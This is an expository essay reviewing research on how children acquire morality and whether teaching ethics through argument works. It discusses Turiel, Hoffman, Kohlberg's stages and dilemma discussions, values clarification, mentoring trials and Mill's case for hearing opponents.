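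This seems right about the order of learning. With practice, pupils get better at discussing a found wallet, so a teacher can introduce arguments before she has finished forming their habits. Curren's proposal assumes that this practice also makes pupils want to act on the better argument, which doesn't follow from their getting better at discussion. So Peters's paradox mostly describes a rough sequence, but it leaves open what the child brings to her first argument.

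### What small children already distinguish

According to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, as summarised in *The effects of a short-term parent education program on the moral development of children* (Leveroni, 1983), children between two and seven think that right means obeying adults and wrong means disobeying them. Kohlberg's lowest stage is similar. If this account were correct, arguments about an act's merits would not persuade a young child, who would only want to know what the adult had said.

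The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues devised a simple way to check. An interviewer describes or shows a child two kinds of misbehaviour. One kind hurts somebody or treats them unfairly, such as hitting or taking another child's snack. The other breaks a convention, such as the rule about where to sit at story time. The child says whether each act is wrong, and the interviewer then asks whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it here. The interviewer also asks whether it would be all right at another school, or if the teacher allowed it.

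A child who thinks "wrong" just means "forbidden" should stop objecting to any act once the rule against it is removed.

Judith Smetana (1981), in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules*, put such questions to 44 children aged from two and a half to nearly five. The children rated the harmful acts as more serious and more deserving of punishment, and were more likely to say those acts would be wrong without a rule. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), Larry Nucci and Turiel asked preschoolers about incidents they had just seen, and the children's answers matched the researchers' sorting in more than four cases out of five. Donna Weston and Turiel (1980), in *Act–Rule Relations*, told children aged five to eleven about a school that allowed hitting. At every age, most said the school was wrong to allow it, although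 they accepted that a school could set its own clothing policy.

Smetana and Braeges (1990), in *The Development of Toddlers' Moral and Conventional Judgments*, found no sign that children distinguish moral from conventional rules soon after their second birthday. Children approaching three began to say that harmful acts would be wrong elsewhere too, and by about three and a half they also treated these acts as wrong regardless of rules.

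These results are strong evidence against the view that early morality is merely obedience. A four-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it must be using some standard besides what adults say. In the usual interviews, children mostly say that hitting is wrong because it hurts.

These findings do not show that the standard is innate or that nobody taught it. Nucci and Turiel also watched how people in the preschools reacted to misbehaviour. Children responded to harm done to other children but hardly ever to breaches of convention. Adults responded to both, and tended to mention the victim's feelings after harm and rules or good order after a breach of convention. A child could learn the distinction from those reactions as well as from the victim's crying.

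Cultures also differ in which acts they treat as wrong regardless of authority. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed children and adults in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, who saw some rules about food and mourning as binding in the same way that American children see the rule against hitting. Young children therefore have an idea of wrongness that doesn't depend on authority, but which acts they consider wrong in this sense varies with their upbringing.

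A more serious limit on improving conduct by argument is that young children may not yet connect their moral judgments with how wrongdoing would feel. In *Children's Understanding of Moral Emotions*, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian (1988) told children about a child who steals sweets. Four-year-olds knew that stealing is wrong, a judgment that an argument could build on, but most expected the thief to feel good because he had got the sweets. By the age of eight, most expected him to feel bad. Predicting somebody else's feelings is not the same as having a motive, and the younger children may simply have been thinking about the sweets. Still, the result resembles Aristotle's picture of people who know what is noble by hearsay.

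### How an explanation might take hold

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman argued in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) that parents make this connection when they discipline a child. Suppose a boy pushes his sister off a swing. His mother could send him to his room, which Hoffman called power assertion. Or she could say, "Look, she's crying. You pushed her and she's hurt her knee," which he called induction.

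The boy has to listen to the explanation for it to work. Hoffman accepted that some pressure usually helps, because a child in the middle of getting his way tends to ignore a calm remark. Too much pressure frightens or angers him, and he then thinks about his mother and himself instead of his sister. With the right amount, he notices her distress and feels some of it, because another person's crying tends to upset even very young children. When his mother explains that *he* caused the distress, his empathy turns into guilt.

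Finally, after many such episodes, the boy remembers that pushing people hurts them, along with the unpleasant feeling, but forgets which adult told him and when. When he next wants to push somebody, the thought that it would hurt them seems to be his own. This is how Hoffman explains internalisation. A child who has mainly been threatened remembers instead that pushing gets him into trouble, which gives him no reason to hold back when nobody is looking.

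Like Proast in the earlier dispute about force, Hoffman would use mild pressure to get a learner to listen to a reason. He expects severe pressure to defeat the purpose, much as the forbidden-toy experiments suggest. Like Aristotle, he thinks the reason works only on a learner with the appropriate feeling. But he places that feeling much earlier in life than Aristotle did, in a capacity for empathy that children have before they can follow an argument. He also thinks the learner has the feeling and takes in the reason at the same time.

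The research behind this account is mostly correlational. Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, compared the discipline that American twelve- and thirteen-year-olds received with several signs of conscience, such as guilt and owning up. Among middle-class children, a mother's use of induction was generally associated with a stronger conscience, and her use of power assertion with a weaker one. Few such links appeared among working-class children. Julia Krevans and John Gibbs (1996), in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline*, found that children of more inductive parents were more empathic and more helpful, and that the difference in empathy seemed to account for the difference in behaviour, as Hoffman's theory predicts.

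Larger collections of studies show weak associations in the same direction. In *Parenting and Prosocial Behaviors* (2021), Tiffany Wong, Chiaki Konishi and Xiaoxue Kong combined 124 studies. Children of authoritative parents, who are warm and firm and explain their demands, were somewhat more helpful and considerate than others, and children of authoritarian parents somewhat less so. Both correlations were weaker than 0.2, so each parenting style was associated with less than four percent of the variation in children's behaviour. Authoritative parenting also involves more than induction. Parents who explain things are usually affectionate too, and the affection may matter more.

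It is also unclear whether a mother's discipline shapes her child's behaviour or the behaviour shapes the discipline. A mother can reason with a child who listens, but if her son laughs and pushes his sister again, she may end up shouting. A researcher who visits later will find a badly behaved child with a power-assertive mother. Parents and children also share genes, so a calm, sympathetic mother may have a calm, sympathetic son for reasons unrelated to what she says to him. Following families over time helps show whether the behaviour or the discipline came first, but it does not rule out the genetic explanation.

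A child's temperament may also affect how well discipline works. Grazyna Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, followed children from toddlerhood to the age of five. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience later among fearful toddlers but not among fearless ones, for whom a close, responsive relationship with the mother predicted it instead. Perhaps a mild rebuke does not worry a fearless child enough to make him pay attention, which would fit Hoffman's account. If so, explanation works differently for different children.

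An experiment that assigned parents at random to learn induction could avoid most of these problems. Leveroni did this on a small scale in Massachusetts, assigning 30 children aged eight and nine, with their mothers, to either a training group or a control group. Over four meetings, the mothers in the training group learned to use induction and to discuss moral dilemmas with their children. Two weeks after the last meeting, both groups of children reasoned better, on average, about Piaget's stories, but only the trained group's gain was statistically significant.

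Leveroni concluded that the programme worked, but that comparison cannot support the conclusion. With 15 children in a group, two nearly equal gains can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. The relevant test is whether the trained group gained more than the control group. The study also measured how children reasoned about stories, so even a clear result would not have shown whether they treated anyone better. Induction remains a plausible account of how a reason can become a motive, and the evidence for it is fairly consistent but mostly correlational.

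### Company without instruction

There is much firmer evidence for a method that includes no lessons in argument. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Fabian Kosse, Thomas Deckers and colleagues (2020) studied a German mentoring programme, Balu und Du. The mentors, mostly university students, each spent an afternoon a week for about a year with one primary-school child, cooking, playing football, visiting a zoo or just talking. The researchers randomly chose which of several hundred children from poorer families would be offered a mentor.

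The researchers measured prosociality, meaning a disposition to help and trust others, in three ways. The children divided tokens, exchangeable for toys, between themselves and another child. They also answered questions about how far they trusted people, and their mothers reported how considerate they were. On the combined measure, the children offered a mentor scored higher than the others after the programme, and still did two years later. The difference was large enough to close the gap with children from better-off families.

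Mothers who know that their child has had a mentor may be inclined to see an improvement, so their reports are the weakest of the three measures. The sharing task avoids this problem, but giving away a few tokens is a small sacrifice. Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Kosse (2021) later tested something closer to the found wallet in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*. About four years after the programme ended, the children did a task in which they could gain by misreporting a private result, and the mentored children were more honest. Nobody had trained them for that task, so the effect appears to have lasted and generalised.

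Random assignment rules out the explanation that easier children attracted better treatment. So changing the people children spend time with can make them behave better, without threats or a curriculum of arguments. This supports Aristotle's view that character forms through what people do and whom they do it with, and it counts against the view that argument is the only alternative to force.

It is less clear which part of the mentoring was responsible, because the trial only compared having a mentor with not having one. The children may have copied their mentors, enjoyed the attention, or grown more trusting because an adult kept turning up. They also spent a year talking with a friendly student, who must sometimes have explained their own choices, but nobody recorded how many reasons the children heard.

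## What happened when schools taught ethics through argument?

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, many American teachers gave pupils moral choices to discuss and held back from telling them the answer. This was much closer to the claim about moral learning than the work of the German mentors, who kept children company and left lessons to school. The two main methods were values clarification, which asked pupils to work out what they themselves valued, and dilemma discussion, which came out of Kohlberg's psychology and had them argue about what somebody in a difficult situation ought to do.

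### Values clarification

The American educators Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon introduced values clarification in *Values and Teaching* (1966). Dabdoub (2021), in *Apuntes para una historia de la Clarificación de valores*, traces much of it to the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that people lose touch with their own values when they adopt other people's to win approval. Raths and his colleagues believed that families, churches, schools and the media gave children so many conflicting messages that many ended up apathetic or drifting, so they did not want teachers to add another.

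On their account, something counts as a person's value only if it meets seven criteria. The person must have:

1. chosen it freely
2. chosen it from alternatives
3. chosen it after thinking about the consequences of each alternative
4. prized it
5. affirmed it to other people
6. acted on it
7. acted on it repeatedly.

Someone who believes in democracy but never does anything about it has an attitude, on this test, and not a value.

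The first three criteria look much like exposure to arguments for alternatives, but they require alternatives and include little about arguments. In 1975 the psychologist Anne Colby complained that the method did not let pupils ask each other *why* they had made their choices (Ryan, 1989, *Incoherence and Contradiction in the Values Clarification Movement*). Wagner (1981), in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism*, objects that Simon and his colleagues told children to weigh alternatives without explaining how to weigh them or what counts as a good argument. He thinks their procedure would suit a child choosing a soft drink, because she can try several and notice which she likes best without having to justify her choice.

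The most common charge against values clarification was that it gave no grounds for calling any choice wrong. Ryan points out that Simon's handbook for teachers lists growing one's hair longer alongside improving race relations, as if they were the same sort of question. He adds that a criminal who prizes his way of life would get top marks under the method. Suttle (1982), in *Moral Education Versus Values Clarification*, says that nothing in it would have discouraged Hitler.

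In a 1971 talk, *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg describes a junior high school teacher who often discussed cheating with her class and always lost, because "they still argue cheating is all right". Since she believed everyone should form their own opinion, she didn't know what to say next. Kohlberg thought values clarification was a useful part of social studies, but that it left teachers in her position. In his view, relativists confuse the fact that people hold different values with the claim that no value is justified for everyone.

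In the method's defence, the 1978 edition of *Values and Teaching* denied that every belief is as good as every other. Harmin and Simon had already argued in 1967 that teachers were free to state their own values, but that pupils needed practice, not just their teacher's views, to learn how to choose when two values conflict. Howard Kirschenbaum, who revised the method in the 1970s, argued that it taught moral values implicitly. In his view, pupils learned respect by listening carefully to each other, fairness and empathy by considering other points of view, and honesty by closing the gap between what they said and what they did.

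Kirschenbaum may well be right about how pupils learned to treat each other during the lesson. But a pupil can listen respectfully to her classmates, explain that she prizes money, and keep the cash from the wallet. Ryan also asks why pupils should examine consequences at all unless some are better than others, and the method gave them no standard for judging which are better.

Evaluations of the method were discouraging. Alan Lockwood reviewed more than ten studies in 1978 and, according to Dabdoub, found no demonstrated effect on pupils' self-esteem, self-concept, personal adjustment or values. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research / In Search of Effective Character Education* (1993), a review from an American association of educators, reports that for any given outcome, the predicted change seldom appeared in more than 20 percent of the studies. This is a crude measure, because a small study can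 easily miss a real effect. Lockwood also complained that he could not tell exactly what the method was supposed to achieve. Still, one handbook sold 600,000 copies, so the method had many chances to produce a clear success.

By the early 1980s, values clarification had lost most of its following. Kirschenbaum himself eventually moved to character education, which teaches particular virtues directly. He wrote in 2000 that the fatal flaw of values clarification was that it took traditional values for granted. It assumed that people already had enough decency, sense of right and wrong, and strength of character to choose well once they had examined their feelings and the alternatives.

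### Piaget's marble players

Kohlberg's alternative started from Piaget's work. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget described how Swiss boys played marbles and what they said about the rules. The younger boys thought of the rules as fixed and handed down by their elders, although they often broke them. From about age ten, boys increasingly thought of the rules as agreements that the players could change if everyone consented.

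Piaget attributed the difference to two kinds of relationship. In a relationship of constraint, a child respects an adult who doesn't have to justify himself, so the child accepts the adult's rule without understanding it. Cooperation is a relationship between equals. A boy who wants to change the rules of marbles has to persuade his friends, which requires him to see the game from their side. Piaget thought that children acquire a morality of their own mainly through cooperation.

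The later interviews with preschoolers count against Piaget's account of early childhood, but they don't show whether children learn more from equals than from adults. There is good reason to think they might, since a pupil may accept a teacher's conclusion because the teacher said it. The pupil has less reason to defer to a classmate who gives the same argument, and has to consider whether it is any good.

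### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to adolescents. He asked 75 American boys about hypothetical dilemmas and questioned them again as they grew up. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The radium in it cost him $200, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

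Kohlberg assigned each answer to one of six stages based on the reasons given. He grouped the stages into three levels: preconventional (stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6).

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why a person should obey rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment and defers to those with power | To avoid punishment |
| 2 | It meets one's own needs, and sometimes other people's in exchange | To get rewards and have favours returned |
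| 3 | It helps or pleases others and earns their approval | To avoid disapproval |
| 4 | It does one's duty and maintains the social order | To avoid blame from legitimate authorities, and guilt |
| 5 | It respects individual rights and standards that society has examined and agreed | To keep the respect of an impartial observer who cares about the community |
| 6 | It follows universal principles of justice that one has chosen for oneself | To avoid condemning oneself |

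Two people can give opposite verdicts on the Heinz dilemma and be at the same stage, or agree for very different reasons. In Taiwan, Kohlberg told boys about a man who could save his starving wife only by stealing food. Many said he should steal it because otherwise he would have to pay for her funeral. In an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, boys said he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 2.

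Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere go through the stages in the same order and never skip one, although many stop before the end. The highest stage, stage 6, was the weakest part of his scale. *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, a 1981 review by Berkowitz, quotes Kohlberg's later admission that none of the people he had followed into adulthood had reached stage 6, and that "maybe it was all my imagination in the first place". This matters less for schools, because hardly any pupils reason above stage 4.

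### Why one stage above?

Kohlberg thought each stage keeps what was useful in the one before and makes distinctions that the earlier one could not. A pupil at stage 2 can explain why Heinz should steal the drug for a wife who cooks his meals, but struggles to explain why he should steal it for a wife too ill to do anything for him. If a classmate says that a good husband stands by his wife whatever she can do for him, the pupil hears a stage 3 reason that covers both cases.

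Kohlberg expected pupils to change most when they heard moral reasoning one stage above their own. Arguments at their own stage would add nothing new, and arguments from several stages higher would be too hard to understand. He relied on experiments by his colleague James Rest, which he took to show that children often understand the next stage up and, when they do, prefer it to their own.

Kohlberg thought that hearing the better argument isn't enough. When his son was six, the boy said that people don't steal only because they are afraid of the police. Kohlberg replied that most people think stealing is wrong and would not want others to take their things. His son answered that "it's sort of crazy not to steal if there were no police". Kohlberg concluded that children are confident in their moral opinions, so a teacher first has to make them dissatisfied with their reasoning, using a problem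 that their principles don't solve and classmates who disagree about it.

Kohlberg's method exposes pupils to arguments for alternatives, but it favours some arguments over others. The teacher thinks some of the pupils' reasons are better than others, though she doesn't tell them whether Heinz should steal the drug. Kohlberg says that in his own trials the teacher would "support and clarify" the higher-stage reasons. He could therefore reject the relativism of values clarification without giving pupils a list of right answers, but his method depends on the ranking of stages being correct.

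### The experiments

Turiel ran the first experimental test in 1966, with 44 seventh-grade boys. An adult assessed each boy's main stage of moral reasoning, then talked through dilemmas with him and offered arguments on both sides. Depending on the boy's group, these arguments were one stage below his own, one stage above or two stages above. A control group heard no arguments. On a second test about a week later, the boys who had heard arguments one stage above their own had moved furthest towards that stage, relative to the controls.

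According to Berkowitz, the boys in Turiel's experiment developed very little. The control group's reasoning got worse, the treated boys' reasoning stayed about the same, and Turiel counted the difference as a gain relative to the controls. Berkowitz also thinks that nobody should expect a single session to change a boy's stage, since such changes normally take years. Turiel came to share several of these criticisms.

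Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's graduate students, tried a longer treatment in real classes. Kohlberg doubted that it would have much effect, according to *Moral Education Through the Development of The Moral Atmosphere of The School*. He became personally involved in moral education only after Blatt had obtained measurable changes in students' moral stage, according to *Building Democratic Community*. Blatt and Kohlberg published the results in *The Effects of Classroom Moral Discussion upon Children's Level of Moral Judgment* (1975).

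Blatt first discussed dilemmas with a Sunday-school class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds once a week for twelve weeks. Nearly two-thirds of them moved up a stage. He then worked in state schools with pupils of about the same age and others aged fifteen and sixteen. Some groups had discussions led by Blatt, some discussed the dilemmas without a leader, and others had no discussions. The pupils in the groups Blatt led gained more than the controls and were still ahead a year later.

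In his 1971 talk, Kohlberg described a procedure in which pupils at stage 2 argued with pupils at stage 3, and the teacher supported the stage 3 arguments. The stage 3 pupils then argued with pupils at stage 4 about a new dilemma. He reported that 35 percent of junior high and high school pupils moved up one stage in about four months, compared with 5 percent of the controls. If the treatment explains the difference, it moved about three pupils in ten up a stage, an average gain of 0.3 of a stage per pupil.

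These results are much better evidence than Turiel's, mainly because the treatment was longer and the gains lasted. But they have two weaknesses. First, Blatt was an enthusiast leading his own programme, so ordinary teachers might not get the same results. Second, as *Moral Education Through the Development of The Moral Atmosphere of The School* notes, teachers used the same dilemmas with which Kohlberg assessed people's stages. Pupils who spent months discussing such stories may only have learned how to talk about them. A test would need to include other kinds of problems to show that the gains generalised.

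*Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) reports a study of moral discussions run by regular classroom teachers. The amount of discussion and the kind of preparation varied. Researchers tested pupils' stages of moral reasoning before and after, and observed the teachers during the year. Pupils advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others. They were more likely to advance if their class held more discussions, if its pupils started at a wider range of stages, and if the teacher was skilled at getting them to explain their reasoning.

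So ordinary teachers can do this, but not reliably. It is harder to say why results differed between classrooms. The researchers varied the number of discussions but not how skilful the teachers were, and a teacher who is good at drawing out reasons may be good at many other things. The pupils also started at a low stage. Berkowitz reports that only 4 of 235 junior and senior high school pupils in the study used any stage 4 reasoning. Most of the moral progress they could make was from looking after themselves to being a good friend or family member, rather than towards universal principles.

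### Did the higher stage do the work?

By the late 1970s, handbooks for teachers treated the one-stage-above rule as established. Berkowitz checked the research behind it and found that writers had repeatedly misreported Rest's experiments.

They claimed that people prefer the stage just above their own, but Rest's subjects typically preferred the highest stage he showed them, which in one study was stage 6. That preference may have had little to do with moral reasoning. When other researchers wrote the lower-stage statements in more elaborate language, people preferred those instead.

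Only about half of Rest's subjects understood the next stage up, although handbooks also claimed that most people do. Among those who already used a fair amount of reasoning above their main stage, 84 percent understood statements above it, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. People seem able to follow a better argument mainly when they have already begun to reason that way.

The other experiments provided little evidence that pupils gain most from arguments one stage above their own. Charles Blake Keasey found that these arguments produced larger gains than others when he tested pupils the next day, but not two weeks later. Another study found gains from such arguments but did not compare them with arguments from any other stage.

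Another objection was that the rule was hard to apply in class. A teacher would have to identify the stage of each remark while thirty pupils waited, then think of a reply exactly one stage higher. Berkowitz, who had scored more than a thousand moral interviews, thought it unrealistic to expect classroom teachers to master this skill.

In the printed transcripts of the lessons, Blatt hardly ever offered a clear higher-stage argument. He pointed out contradictions, paraphrased pupils in exaggerated form, and raised awkward complications. In a demonstration lesson from Colby's study, the researchers scored many of the pupils' remarks, but none of the leader's was clear enough to score. So the lessons that people cited in support of the rule had mostly not followed it. Pupils may still have heard higher-stage reasoning from one another.

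This would explain why mixed classes did better in Colby's study, and why middle-class children in Blatt's study gained almost as much from discussions without a leader. It is also roughly what Piaget would have predicted. Berkowitz recommends exposing pupils to reasoning somewhat better than their own, but he thinks it should come from classmates, with the teacher asking questions and keeping the discussion on the moral problem.

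### Working on each other's reasoning

Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton tested this with pairs of undergraduates, who discussed dilemmas on their own five times over about two months. Students gained most when their partner was about a third of a stage above them. They gained less if the gap was between two-thirds of a stage and a full stage, if there was no gap, or if they had no discussions.

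A third of a stage is a small difference. It might separate a student who reasons entirely at stage 3 from one who mostly reasons at stage 3 but gives stage 4 reasons at least a fifth of the time. Such partners understand each other easily, and one of them sometimes says something the other would not have thought of. Berkowitz describes this as the best mixture of shared and new reasoning.

But well-matched partners can still learn nothing if they just take turns stating their opinions. *Measuring the Developmental Features of Moral Discussion* (Berkowitz and Gibbs, 1983) therefore examined what people said to each other. It focused on "transactive" discussion, in which each speaker works on the other's reasoning, for example by extending it, finding a contradiction in it, or combining it with their own. Pairs who later advanced had used more of it than pairs who did not. The difference was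 clearest for remarks that changed or challenged the other person's reasoning rather than restated it.

Suppose two pupils disagree about the wallet. One says the owner deserves to lose the cash because he was careless. The other replies that the wallet is still his, even if he was careless. The first pupil has heard an argument for the alternative, but she can easily ignore it. If her classmate instead asks whether someone who forgets to lock his door deserves to be burgled, she has to defend her principle, limit it or give it up.

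This finding suggests that exposure to other arguments may be the least important part of moral learning. Learners seem to benefit more from having to answer someone who has understood their argument and found something wrong with it. The evidence is correlational, however. Students who were about to advance anyway may have been better at this sort of conversation, which would make it a sign of development rather than its cause. Berkowitz wanted schools to train pupils in transactive discussion, and a trial that assigned this training at random would help to show whether it causes development. It would also be useful to separate the effect of hearing better reasons from that of hearing opposing opinions, as the Canadian psychologist Lawrence Walker later tried to do.

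### How large are the gains?

The main meta-analysis, *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) by Andre Schlaefli, Rest and Stephen Thoma, combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. In this test, people read a dilemma and rate how important each prepared statement is for deciding it.

| Type of programme | Effect on moral judgment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Dilemma discussion | 0.41 |
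| Personality development | 0.36 |
| Academic courses in humanities and social studies | 0.09 |
| Programmes shorter than three weeks | 0.09 |

Programmes in personality development had participants reflect on themselves and their relationships, often with training in counselling or empathy. They did almost as well as dilemma discussion. So the meta-analysis supports discussion over ordinary academic teaching, but it doesn't show that arguing about dilemmas has an effect that other guided reflection lacks.

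The averages also overstate the effect in schools. Adults of 24 and over improved by 0.61 standard deviations, but junior high and high school pupils improved by only a little over 0.2. Schlaefli and his co-authors warned that other differences between the studies might explain this gap, such as that adults tended to be volunteers. Extending a programme beyond twelve weeks did not seem to increase its effect.

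Berkowitz points out that the test measures how people evaluate reasons someone else wrote, whereas Kohlberg's interview measures whether they can produce reasons themselves. A pupil might learn to recognise an impressive-sounding statement without being able to come up with it.

Interview studies had similar results, though, according to the reviews ASCD describes. In about 80 percent of semester-long studies, pupils who discussed dilemmas and encountered examples of next-stage reasoning moved up by an average of a quarter to half a stage, usually less than a third. This is close to the 0.3 implied by Kohlberg's early figures, and few results in moral education have been as consistent.

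Later meta-analyses mostly concern university students and working adults. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009), Ethan Waples and colleagues combined evaluations of 25 business ethics programmes and found that the programmes had little effect. The programmes used a variety of teaching methods, so the result is better evidence about ethics courses in general than about discussion.

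All these gains are in judgment. None of the dilemma studies that ASCD reviewed measured pupils' behaviour. Kohlberg argued that conduct matches reasoning at the highest stages, but the pupils were far below them, and reviewers have found only weak links between reasoning and conduct. ASCD also describes a study of fourth- and eighth-graders in which pupils at stage 2 had more conduct problems than those at stage 1 or stage 3. If the stage causes the conduct, moving a class from stage 1 to stage 2 would count as progress on Kohlberg's scale but lead to more conduct problems.

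### Just communities

Kohlberg was never satisfied with discussion alone. He ended his 1971 talk by calling the classroom method "only a way station to genuine moral education", which would require pupils to participate fully in running a just school. In the late 1970s he went further and made shared norms, rather than each pupil's own reasoning, a central aim.

This brought Kohlberg closer to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that children become moral by joining a group and respecting its rules. Piaget had criticised Durkheim for relying on adult authority. According to *Kohlbergs Extract* (2021), Kohlberg eventually realised that Piaget had attacked a somewhat caricatured version of Durkheim's view. Like Piaget, Durkheim thought that moral conduct requires understanding and free will, and that a classroom's structure of authority inevitably affects moral education.

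The best-known "just community" was the Cluster School, a small alternative school within a public high school in Massachusetts. Students and teachers discussed the school's actual problems and agreed on rules at community meetings, where each person had one vote. In *Lawrence Kohlberg's Approach to Moral Education* (1989), F. Clark Power, Ann Higgins and Kohlberg describe a meeting about nine dollars stolen from a student's purse. One student argued that the theft was everybody's fault, because people did not care enough about the community. The members decided that if nobody returned the money by a certain date, each of them would pay fifteen cents to replace it.

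This differed from a lesson on the Heinz dilemma because the students knew the victim, the thief was probably in the room, and the argument ended in a decision that required everyone to give something up. The students who won the argument also had to follow the rule.

Over four years, Power and his colleague Joseph Reimer followed four problems at the school: race relations, stealing, drug use and absence from class. ASCD says students eventually changed their behaviour in every area except drug use. The teachers thought the school needed a rule against drugs, but the students didn't agree that drug use was a problem, so the community never formed a shared norm.

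These are changes in conduct, which nobody had tried to measure in the dilemma lessons. But the evidence is a case study of one small, unusual school with no comparison group, reported by researchers involved in the project. Argument also does not explain all of the change. ASCD attributes the changes to strong peer pressure within a democratic setting, and the group enforced the rules it had agreed on. The students had voted for the fifteen-cent penalty, but a student who had argued against it would still have had to pay.

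## Does hearing the other side matter, or only hearing reasons?

Pupils in Blatt's and Colby's classes heard classmates disagree with them about what somebody ought to do, and some of those classmates also gave better reasons. If the better reasons alone caused the gains, a teacher could drop the debate and explain the best case for the right answer. She would need to present the alternatives only if disagreement itself contributes to the gains.

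### Mill's case for opponents

John Stuart Mill thought hearing the other side adds a great deal. The second chapter of his *On Liberty* (1859) defends the freedom to express unpopular opinions for four reasons. The unpopular opinion may be true. It may be mostly false but contain a truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Eventually they will also forget what it means, and it will stop influencing how they live.

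A teacher who tells her class not to steal is unlikely to be wrong, so the first two reasons give her little cause to invite opponents. The other two, one about understanding and one about conduct, apply to her directly. Evidence for the claim about understanding is not evidence for the claim about conduct.

Mill writes that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Someone who can't answer the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring his own opinion, even if it happens to be correct. Mill also thinks the learner has to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and will defend them in earnest. If he hears them only from his own teachers, who will present them in their own way and add refutations, he will never feel how difficult the question is.

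Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where he says all the argument is on one side. In morals and other complicated subjects, he says, most of the case for an opinion consists of refuting its rivals. This is less convincing for the basic prohibitions that Hand treats as settled, since a child can understand why it is wrong to torture a cat without hearing anyone defend it.

Mill takes his evidence about conduct from the Christians of his own day. They sincerely say that they should love their neighbours and that the poor are blessed, but he estimates that not one in a thousand tests his behaviour against such sayings. They follow the customs of their country and class instead. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith against a hostile majority, lived by it. Mill concludes that both teachers and learners stop thinking about a doctrine once nobody opposes it.

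Mill's comparison of early and Victorian Christians is weak evidence for the power of argument. Joining a persecuted sect took unusual commitment, whereas most Victorian Christians had inherited their religion, so average commitment would have fallen as membership grew, however much people argued. Mill also concedes that people cannot fully grasp some truths until they have experienced them personally, although he thinks they will understand more beforehand if they have heard those truths debated.

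### Taking disagreement and reasoning apart

Turiel's experiment and others like it could not separate the effect of hearing conflicting opinions from the effect of hearing better reasoning. Berkowitz reports that subjects developed when Tracy and Cross (1973) gave them arguments one stage above their own, but these subjects heard arguments on both sides of the issue. Lawrence Walker addressed this problem in an experiment with children, reported in *Sources of Cognitive Conflict for Stage Transition in Moral Development* (1983). A child might be unsettled by someone who disagrees with her without reasoning any better, or by someone who agrees with her for a better reason.

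A more recent experiment isolates disagreement by using an opponent who gives no reasons. Li and Tomasello (2022), in *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, had 129 American children aged four to five and a half discuss stories about fairness with a hedgehog puppet over video. Children this age tend to favour equal shares whatever the circumstances. In one story, two boys want cookies and only one has had breakfast. Each child decided whether both should get the same or one should get more.

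In the training stories, the puppet either agreed or disagreed with whatever the child decided, and either asked for the child's reasons or did not. It gave no reasons of its own. Then, without the puppet, the children judged new stories about cookies and punishments. The table shows how often they gave more to the person who deserved more.

| What the puppet did | Training stories | New stories |
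|---|---|---|
| Agreed, did not ask for reasons | 19% | 24% |
| Disagreed, did not ask for reasons | 41% | 45% |
| Agreed, asked for reasons | 47% | 36% |
| Disagreed, asked for reasons | 42% | 34% |

Both disagreement and requests for reasons changed the children's decisions during training. On the new stories, only the children who had faced disagreement but no requests for reasons clearly differed from those in the first row. Li and Tomasello suggest that disagreement is a sign that one may have overlooked something. They suspect that the combination in the last row overwhelmed the children, who had to defend a decision immediately after hearing that the puppet opposed it.

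A simpler explanation may be that the children copied what they heard. Whenever a child chose equal shares in a story where one person deserved more, the disagreeing puppet proposed giving more to that person. So it repeatedly showed the children the answer the researchers were looking for, while the agreeing puppet repeatedly endorsed the equal shares that most children had started with. A puppet that disagreed by proposing an equally poor answer would have been a better test of disagreement itself. When the researchers counted only decisions that a child could back with a valid reason, the advantage of disagreement shrank to 33 percent against 19 percent, which fell just short of statistical significance.

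The experiment still bears on the claim, because these children encountered alternatives without any arguments for them. If the effect is real, some of what people seem to learn from an opponent's argument may come from noticing that he disagrees.

Other work suggests that people may not need an opponent present to improve their moral reasoning. In *The effect of reflective abstraction versus peer-focused discussions* (2000), Binfet randomly assigned 97 Canadian sixth- and seventh-graders to four groups, which met for forty minutes a week over ten weeks. One group discussed moral dilemmas, and another reflected on the issues in the dilemmas individually. The other two were placebo groups, one for discussion and one for reflection. Both dilemma groups improved their moral reasoning more than their placebo groups did, and they did not differ from each other.

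With about 24 pupils in each group, Binfet could easily have missed a moderate difference between discussion and reflection. A dilemma also contains a conflict already, so a pupil who thinks about it alone may work out the opposing case herself. That would be consistent with Mill's view. He knew that agreement on some questions would grow as knowledge advanced, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents that would make the difficulties just as vivid.

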